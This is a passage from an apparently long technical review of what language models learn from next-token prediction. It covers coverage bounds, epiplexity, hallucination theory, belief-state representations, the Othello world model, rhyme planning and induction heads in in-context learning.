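The coverage profile is computed over prompts $x$ and whole responses $y$ drawn from the data distribution $\pi$. It is the share of these responses to which the model $\hat\pi$ gives at most 1/N of their probability under $\pi$. Despite the name, a lower value is better. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of a response's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\hat\pi$, and this average can hide a few very bad cases.

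Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one right answer, which the data distribution always gives. Model A assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5 on every question. Model B assigns it 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.01 on the other 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer (nats) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage profile at N = 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Questions solved with one attempt | 50% | 86% |
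| Questions solved with ten attempts | 99.9% | 91% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better with one attempt, but Model A does better with ten. Model B would need about 300 attempts at each of the ten hard questions to solve 95% of them. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models to reason about graphs. The KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did.

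A low enough KL divergence guarantees good coverage, since the coverage profile is at most the divergence divided by log(N/*e*). But this divergence is measured over the whole response, so it usually grows with length. If a model's divergence is 0.01 nats on each of 1,000 tokens, the total is 10 nats, and lowering the bound to 10% would take about 7 × 10⁴³ attempts.

Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is "yes" and the rest are "no". A training set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no "yes". If it contains none, the best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss and the divergence infinite, but the model still covers 99.9% of answers.

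Chen and colleagues prove that this is part of a general pattern. If a model gives a training example less than 1/N of its true probability, the model's loss on that example exceeds the true distribution's by at least log N nats. A model that leaves many examples uncovered therefore can't be the one that fits the training data best. They use this to derive a bound on coverage that, unlike the KL divergence, need not grow with response length. Next-token prediction thus favours good coverage, even though two imperfect models can rank differently on loss and coverage, as A and B do.

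The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Ordinary gradient descent may do worse. In a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues show that its coverage can be worse on long sequences, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length. A further assumption, which matters more for what pretraining can teach, is that the data distribution itself produces good answers reasonably often. Coverage of the training text won't give a model a kind of solution that the text lacks. Sampling tests are needed to measure how often base models produce the right answer in many attempts.

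Good coverage also makes later training easier. Wang considers a simplified form of post-training that adjusts a model's token probabilities to favour a reward while keeping them close to a starting distribution. If the starting distribution gives all tokens the same probability, part of the bound on lost reward grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. If it comes from an accurate pretrained model, that part grows with the logarithm of the number of plausible tokens, which is 3.0 for 20 tokens.

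### What a limited learner can find

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn things that the process behind the text did not already contain, because its computation is limited. They argue that this is possible even if the ideal minimiser is the training distribution.

One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and on how many of its neighbours are alive. The rule fits in a few lines of code. Suppose a model has to predict the grid 1,000 steps ahead but has time to apply the rule only 50 times. It can still do well in some cases by learning about gliders, small patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps. After 1,000 steps, a glider with nothing in its way will be 250 cells further along each axis. Gliders follow from the rule but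 aren't part of its description, and a learner with unlimited computation wouldn't need to know about them because it could apply the rule 1,000 times.

Finzi and colleagues call the amount of such learnable structure epiplexity. They consider models that run within a fixed computational limit and look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and the remaining unpredictable part. Epiplexity is the information in that model. It can be roughly estimated by measuring the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. The area is almost zero for random passwords, because the loss never falls, and small for repetitive code, because the loss falls at once. It is larger for code for a complicated algorithm, because the network keeps learning new patterns.

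The output of a short program isn't always learnable. Cryptographers design pseudorandom generators, which are short programs whose output no efficient method should be able to distinguish from random bits. A network trained on that output should learn almost nothing, although someone who knew the program and its starting key could predict every bit.

The order of the data can also matter. The products in Yudkowsky's list would be easy to predict if the factors came first, even though in standard information theory the total information is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues report that some orderings lead to a worse training loss but more learned structure and better results on out-of-distribution tasks. A higher loss can therefore come from harder and more instructive data, so comparing losses across datasets doesn't show which one a model learned more from.

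This partly supports Sutskever's argument. A network trained to predict well may learn far more than surface patterns, but it may learn useful regularities without learning the process behind the data. For example, a model could learn how gliders behave without learning the rule that produces them. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure will help with any particular new task.

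### Why fitting text leads to errors

The training distribution includes false statements, so a model that matches it will make some too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models should be expected to make errors even if the training text contains none.

They relate writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them drawn from the training distribution and half of them random errors. Use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

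$$\text{error rate} \ge 2\times(\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. It measures calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if the average forecast chance of rain matches how often it rains.

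Minimizing the cross-entropy loss pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If the accepted statements had a total probability of 0.6 in the model and 0.7 in the training distribution, scaling their probabilities up and the rest down would reduce the loss. At a minimum, no such rescaling can reduce the loss further. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

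Birthdays illustrate the bound. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen the date. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once. There is then about a 20% chance, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, that the next birthday statement is about someone whose birthday the text has not given. A calibrated model states dates about as often as the text does, and for these people it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is for large samples. If calibration is perfect, the correction terms in their theorem reduce it to about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

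This is consistent with the result about the ideal minimiser, which would make no errors if the text had none, because the errors come from having to estimate the distribution from limited text. A program that recited random training documents or always answered "I don't know" would also avoid errors, but it would be a poor model of the distribution. Kalai and colleagues' result therefore doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product, which can give up calibration and decline to answer. Their proof applies to any method of fitting a distribution over text, not just to producing one word at a time.

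Other errors occur because the model can't represent the pattern. A model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came earlier. If the two cases are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it trains on.

All these results depend on what counts as an error. In an earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything the document distribution can produce. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors without requiring the training distribution to produce every valid statement.

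### Text that the training distribution never produces

The expected loss weights each context by its probability, so a context with zero probability adds nothing to it. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor is unique only for contexts that the training distribution can produce. For all other contexts, a model can make any prediction and still have the lowest possible loss. The two addition rules that agree up to five digits are an example.

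Although almost any text has some chance of appearing on the web, errors on extremely rare text affect the expected loss little more than errors on text that never appears. For example, if a kind of sum makes up one context in a billion, an extra loss of 10 nats on each of those contexts raises the expected loss by only 0.00000001 nats. The rule the model uses for those sums will therefore depend mostly on its inductive bias.

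### Models with the same loss

Two models can also differ in usefulness on text from the training distribution. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial languages for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. In one language, a random grammar generated the sentences, and they tested whether a linear probe could recover hidden grammatical categories from a model's internal representations. They trained the models to predict masked tokens, and the lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats.

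| | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two transformers had the same architecture and 235 million parameters each. The adversarial training added an objective meant to make the representations less useful without raising the loss. The lookup table, a hypothetical model that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities, had the lowest possible loss but the worst results. Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary models kept improving on such tests after their loss had levelled off, and that larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

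Equal-loss networks like these would support the claim that the objective doesn't determine what a model is. They also limit Saunshi and colleagues' explanation, because the ordinary transformer's representations were more useful than the true probabilities. Wang gives a simpler reason why the loss can't determine what a model is. One can stretch all the embeddings in some direction and shrink the context representations to compensate. This changes the distances between embeddings but leaves every prediction the same.

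Liu and colleagues propose that gradient descent favours flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Even at the lowest possible loss, training on individual examples still changes the parameters, because text can't be predicted with certainty. Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that these updates gradually move the model towards flatter solutions. In a test on a third task in the artificial language, the ordinary transformer was flatter than the adversarial one (8.0 against 19.3 on a measure where lower is flatter) and more accurate (55.7% against 50.2%). This is a correlation, and the adversarial objective may have harmed the model in other ways too.

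Liu and colleagues analyse a very small case, in which a one-layer transformer learns to predict a hidden bracket in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The model can count the two kinds and take the difference, or it can combine many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both methods predict perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution has features that, after a little further training on labelled examples, almost certainly give the right difference for unbalanced strings as well, which never occurred in pretraining. Their experiments on larger models did not test out-of-distribution text, so it remains open whether flatter solutions help a full-sized language model on such text.

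## What trained models represent internally

Researchers can't tell from the loss alone what a particular model has learned, so they also check whether the numbers inside it correspond to anything in the process that produced its data. The check is easiest when they built that process themselves.

### Tracking a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses as an introductory example a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1), and repeats these three steps forever. The machine is always in one of three states, named here Zero, One and Coin after what it will print next. A reader who joins partway through sees the digits but not the state.

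Each state starts with probability 1/3, and the reader then sees a 1. The machine never prints a 1 in state Zero, always does in One, and does half the time in Coin. Multiplying these chances by 1/3 gives 0, 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing by their total, 1/2, gives the probabilities that the machine was in each state when it printed the 1, which are 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The machine then moves from One to Coin or from Coin to Zero, so it is now in Coin with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. The best prediction for the next symbol is 0, which has probability 2/3.

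In general, if the row of numbers $\eta$ holds the current probabilities of the hidden states, then after token $x$ the new probabilities are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that a machine in each state prints $x$ and moves to each other state. The denominator adds up the results so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Researchers call $\eta$ the belief state. It can contain more than the odds for the next token, as three cases from the same machine show:

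| Digits seen | Zero | One | Coin | Chance that the next digit is 0 | If it is 0, the digit after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, with probability 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | certainly 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | certainly 0 |

A predictor that stored only the next-digit odds could not distinguish these cases, so its predictions would be wrong one step later. But a transformer can access the earlier digits at every step, so it might not need to store the belief state at all.

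Shai and colleagues trained small transformers solely on next-token prediction, using sequences generated by processes with hidden states. One process has three states, so a belief state consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the possible belief states form an intricate fractal. The researchers used linear regression to estimate these probabilities as weighted sums of the 64 numbers in the model's last layer, and the estimates reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the estimated points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

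In that process the next-token odds determine the belief state, so the model might have been representing only the odds. A second process outputs two random bits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token odds. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token odds with an R² of only 0.31. The model therefore kept information about the future beyond the next token, although the researchers could recover it only by combining all the layers.

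The study didn't test whether the model used this information. Training by gradient descent produced a linear representation of the belief states, but a low loss doesn't require one. A transformer with parameters set by hand predicts the second process perfectly without such a representation.

### From small processes to language models

The update rule processes tokens one at a time, while attention handles all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer deals with this mismatch. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, giving older tokens less weight. In one process the paper studies, the weight is multiplied by about 0.55 with each step back. The sum ignores how tokens combine, so it differs from the correct belief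 state, but the rest of the layer transforms it into something very close.

Tracking every combination of hidden states would soon take too many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes at once and merged their outputs into a single token, so the data didn't mark the five parts. A joint belief state would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate ones need only 10. The trained transformer used about 10 and represented the five parts in perpendicular sets of directions. When they made the parts interact, so that separating them harmed prediction, the model still learned the separated version first and added dimensions later. This is an inductive bias towards breaking a process into parts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information.

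We have no list of the hidden states behind natural text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text from a known set of states. Jerpelea picked eight unrelated features of Google's Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal representations into many features, few of them active at a time. The features were arranged in a ring, and the model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea strengthened one feature at a time, with a 5% chance at each token of moving to a neighbouring feature. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on 400,000 of the resulting documents.

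A linear regression partly recovered the belief state from the new model, with an R² of 0.49. The regression's top prediction for the current feature was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the text. But a control model, trained on text in which the features switched at random instead of to a neighbour, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from detecting traces of the current feature, and only a little from having learned which feature tends to follow which.

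In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six existing language models, without further training, with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so the models had probably never seen those 30. Late in the sequences, a regression could read the belief state from the best layer with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the later layers with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match the new one. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. However, the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the result may not hold for hidden processes in general.

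### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves determines the board position exactly, so here the belief state is the board position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as "D3" or "C5", and it learned to predict the next one without being given the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another model without any games that began with one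 of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full game, including that opening, was only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal representations, to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but a small neural network did well, so they concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. The model stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these swap every turn. Once the labels followed this scheme, a linear probe read the board almost perfectly:

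| Method | Squares correct, best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% |
| Guessing each square's most common state at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Neural-network probe: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its internal representations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the model continue. If the model used the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited one. Judged against the edited board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never needed to handle such boards,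 so memorized positions can't explain its success on them. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a simpler edit, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the representations.

These edits are the best evidence in this section for a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced the data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also found board features in seven different language models. But the model doesn't rely only on its board representation to predict moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to combine several methods.

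### Why a model computes what the next token does not need

Surprisingly, a model trained only to predict the next move in Othello also represents the many discs that have no effect on which moves are legal next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains this by tracing how gradients from the loss reach the parameters during training.

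Take the word "cake" in "The chef put the cake in the oven". Training can affect how the model represents "cake" in three ways:

- **Direct learning.** The representation helps predict the next word, "in". Training strengthens whatever makes that prediction better.
- **Pre-caching.** Knowing that cakes are baked barely helps with "in", but it helps with "oven" three words later. Attention lets the later position use the representation of "cake", so the loss on "oven" also changes how the model computes that representation.
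- **Circuit sharing.** The model uses the same parameters at every position. If training on other words or other texts teaches those parameters to compute a feature, they may compute it at "cake" too, even if nothing there needs it.

To separate these effects, choose a representation at position $i$ and block all gradients that pass through it. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with the block in place. Then the full gradient is

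$$\nabla_\theta L = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta (L_i - L_i^{\text{sg}})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_\theta (L_j - L_j^{\text{sg}})}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{sharing}}$$

The blocked terms cancel, so the three parts always add up to the whole gradient.

Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial tasks. In Majority, ten random tokens are followed by ten copies of the most common one, or a mix of the most common ones if they tie. Keeping a running count doesn't help the model predict the first ten tokens, because they are random. In Conditioned Majority, the second half instead repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first half. The model then has to mark which tokens come just after an "A", long before it can use the marks.

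The researchers trained some models with pre-caching blocked, and some with one set of parameters for the first half and another for the second, which limits sharing. Either change made the early features harder to read with a probe, and in both tasks the features were weakest with both changes. Models without pre-caching could still solve Majority, but on Conditioned Majority they got only 76% of answers right, against 99% or more for the others. That task needs two steps of attention, and without pre-caching nothing in training pushes the model to learn the first.

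For Othello, Rofin and colleagues called an occupied square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The researchers then repeated the training run exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the board features towards their final form. Direct learning had a clear positive effect for useful squares and no detectable effect for useless ones. Pre-caching and sharing helped the useless squares, and sharing contributed more. This explains why the model represents the whole board, but the currently irrelevant parts less well. The researchers measured these effects in a single training run and only for the 16 central squares.

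In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats, which more than doubles the perplexity. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well. Simple grammar helps predict the very next word, so direct learning is enough for it. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far through the story a token was.

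### Planning a rhyme

A model can pre-cache information that will be useful later without planning anything it will write. Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A poet could choose that word in advance and write towards it, or could write the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes before writing the lines that ended in them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the finding for general readers. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a different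 word, the model wrote a line that led to that word. The same edits made elsewhere in the text had no effect. Haiku had also gone through post-training, so this doesn't show that pretraining alone produces planning.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, represent a rhyme in advance. They gave each model a first line, such as one ending in "fright", and trained a linear probe to predict the rhyme from the model's representation at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probe predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the start of the second line. But in ordinary text, a probe trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency.

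They then ran each model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the line-break representation from one run into the other. If the model relied on that representation, the second line should switch to the other rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme switched up to 63% of the time. In its early layers, only swapping the representation of the rhyme word changed the rhyme, but around layer 30 the effect moved to the line break. Five attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carried most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, copying the line-break representation had almost no effect at any layer. Those models kept using the last word of the first line.

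The 63% figure is an average over only five pairs of first lines, with results from 40% to 90%, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. *What's the plan?* (2026) also compared rhyming across open models and, according to Ma and Rui, found that most models with up to 30 billion parameters relied on the last word of the first line.

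*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier text that makes it fit, because even a rhyme chosen early might not affect the words before it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it rather than "a". Some models passed this test because they had features for "accountant" that made them write "an", and removing those features changed the article. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead without help from the researchers.

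A model may sometimes seem to anticipate later tokens without preparing for them. Neighbouring words often depend on the same information, so a feature that helps predict one can incidentally help predict the others. Rofin and colleagues trained a simple predictor to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B. The predictor relied more on features that affected the next token than on features whose effects came mainly at later positions.

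### What a probe cannot show

The main weakness of probes is that they show whether information is present but not whether the model uses it. In the Llama and Qwen results, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, yet changing the activations there made almost no difference to the poem. Attention may have copied the information to that position without any later step using it. Showing that a model uses the information requires editing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

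A regression can also succeed by picking up something simpler than the property the researcher has in mind. Balcells and colleagues prompted the models with sequences whose letters were independent, or depended only on the letter before. They then used a regression to read off the belief states of the full process, calculated from the last few letters. It did surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes. A model's representations contain thousands of numbers that carry a lot of information about recent tokens, so a regression can use them to calculate a few probabilities that the model may never have computed. For most processes the regression scored higher when the models read the real sequences, and that difference is better evidence that the models represent belief states than the high score alone.

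A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues' linear probes missed the model's linear representation of the board because the researchers had trained them to classify squares as black or white. Neural-network probes are less likely to miss information, but they can compute more of the answer themselves, which makes it harder to tell what the model has computed.

Editing a representation gives stronger evidence, but the results can also be ambiguous. A belief state includes the odds for the next token, so changing the belief state also changes those odds. Balcells and colleagues tried to change only the rest of the belief state. The change carried through to later layers, but they couldn't establish whether it affected predictions beyond the next token. Even a successful edit shows only that the model uses the representation for the task it was trained on. Edits to the Othello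 model's board representation were successful, but such models have done poorly when researchers trained them to use the board for something new.

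## How models learn tasks from examples in the prompt

A large language model can sometimes learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without the further training that the Othello models needed. For example, if the prompt lists some English words with their French translations and then another English word, a base model will often translate that word correctly, even though none of its parameters change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Unlike facts learned in training, what the model learns this way is lost when the prompt is removed.

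GPT-3 made this ability widely known. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 examples of a task in GPT-3's prompt, as many as would fit in 2,048 tokens. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. A model can't learn the answer to one trivia question from the answers to others, so the examples probably helped by showing what sort of answer to give. Other tasks, such as using an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once, look more like real learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in training.

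### Why prediction rewards it

Documents tend to keep to one topic, format or author. A recipe that starts in grams rarely switches to ounces, and a list that starts by pairing countries with their capitals keeps doing so. A model that infers these regularities from the first few lines can predict the later lines better, so training rewards the inference in almost every document. A prompt made of worked examples resembles the list of countries and capitals.

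Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call the hidden constant a concept. A perfect predictor considers every concept $c$ that the document might have, and weights each by how probable the text so far makes it:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

Take their prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose that one in ten lists about famous people in the training text gives nationalities and the rest give occupations. Suppose also that the word after "was" is the person's nationality with probability 0.8 in a nationality list and 0.2 in an occupation list. The odds of a nationality list then start at 1 to 9, and each example multiplies them by 4.

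| Examples before "Marie Curie was" | Probability of a nationality list | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

This is the belief-state calculation from the previous section, with a hidden state that stays the same throughout the document.

Real prompts complicate this because they join unrelated examples. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such a jump could count as evidence against the right concept. If each jump were five times less likely in nationality lists than in occupation lists, the factor of 4 would fall to 0.8, and more examples would make the model less sure of the right answer. Xie and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor still settles on the right concept if the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps.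 Longer examples help because their inputs also provide evidence.

They tested the theory on GINC, an artificial dataset whose 1,000 documents each followed one of five concepts. Small networks trained on it became more accurate as prompts contained more or longer examples. This ability to learn from examples disappeared when all the training documents shared one concept, because there was then nothing to infer. It also failed on prompts that used five new concepts. The networks had learned a long-range pattern in the training distribution and had no rule for concepts outside it.

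Trained networks only approximate the Bayesian calculation. The order of the examples doesn't affect the odds in the table, but reordering the same four examples on GINC changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A Bayesian predictor also should not, on average, change its forecast when it reads its own guesses as if they were new data, because it has learned nothing. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this condition, which counts against describing them as exact Bayesians. Even so, any method that gets closer to the right concept lowers the loss.

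### A circuit that copies what came next

The Bayesian account describes what a good predictor should output, and leaves open how a transformer computes it. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate its effect with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursley" keeps coming back. Suppose the model splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys", and has just read "urs" for the second time:

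1. In an earlier layer, one attention head has copied into each position some information about the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with this stored information and gives most of its attention to the match, the first "leys".
3. The head copies "leys" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

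Induction heads also make some predictions worse. "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears in the paragraph, so the model gives "Potter" a lower probability than it did before the heads formed.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same stretch, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, as expected, because an induction head relies on another head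 in an earlier layer.

Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together only because they share a cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to let each head match on the previous token directly. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. When the researchers removed the induction heads from finished small models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point, while the change in timing bears on whether the formation of the circuit produced the ability.

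The evidence is weaker for larger models, where Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments and sometimes had only 15 snapshots of training. They suggest that similar heads match tokens by meaning instead of identity, which would let them do much more than copy, but their evidence that such heads produce most of the learning from the prompt in large models is correlational. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the strongest induction head reduced the ability to complete copied sequences, but removing the feedforward block in the same layer reduced it as much or more. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked billion-parameter models and found a gradual rise in induction heads where Olsson and colleagues had seen a jump.

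Induction heads apply a very simple learned rule that works outside the training distribution. The standard test for them is a repeated sequence of random tokens. People almost never write such sequences, but the heads complete the repetition whatever the tokens are.

### Which training data produce the ability

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the properties of language that encourage in-context learning, using pictures in place of words. Their dataset, Omniglot, has 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight images with their labels, then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. By default, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its parameters. But in some sequences, which they call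 bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could copy its label from the earlier examples. Words such as "Dursley" cluster in text in a similar way.

"Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers" (2022) tested whether models could learn the labels of new characters from the prompt. Each prompt contained four labelled images of each of two new characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, and the model had to label another image of one of them. Models learned to do this only if the training data had both a large number of characters and bursty sequences, in which the same character appears several times. Giving each character several possible labels, as ambiguous words have several meanings, also helped. Most changes that improved learning from the prompt made the models worse at recalling labels learned in training.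 Models could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages. They then memorized the labels of the common characters and used the prompt for new ones.

The random labels contradicted the fixed labels of the basic design, so a model that got them right was applying a rule, "copy the label of the matching image", to out-of-distribution inputs. The test was fairly lenient, though, because it scored only the model's choice between 0 and 1.

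Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time without attention, failed Chan and colleagues' Omniglot test with the same number of parameters as the transformers. Yet they did better than transformers on GINC. A likely reason is that GINC requires a network to recognise one of five familiar patterns, while the Omniglot test requires it to find one particular earlier image, which attention does directly.

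### Solving problems outside the training set

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each an input list $x$ and an output $y = w\cdot x$ plus some noise, and the model had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it. The researchers trained each model on a fixed set of tasks and varied the number of tasks in the set.

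A model can solve the training tasks by checking how well each known $w$ fits the examples and averaging them accordingly. This method gives the lowest possible training loss, but can only mix tasks it already knows. The alternative, ridge regression, estimates $w$ afresh from the examples:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

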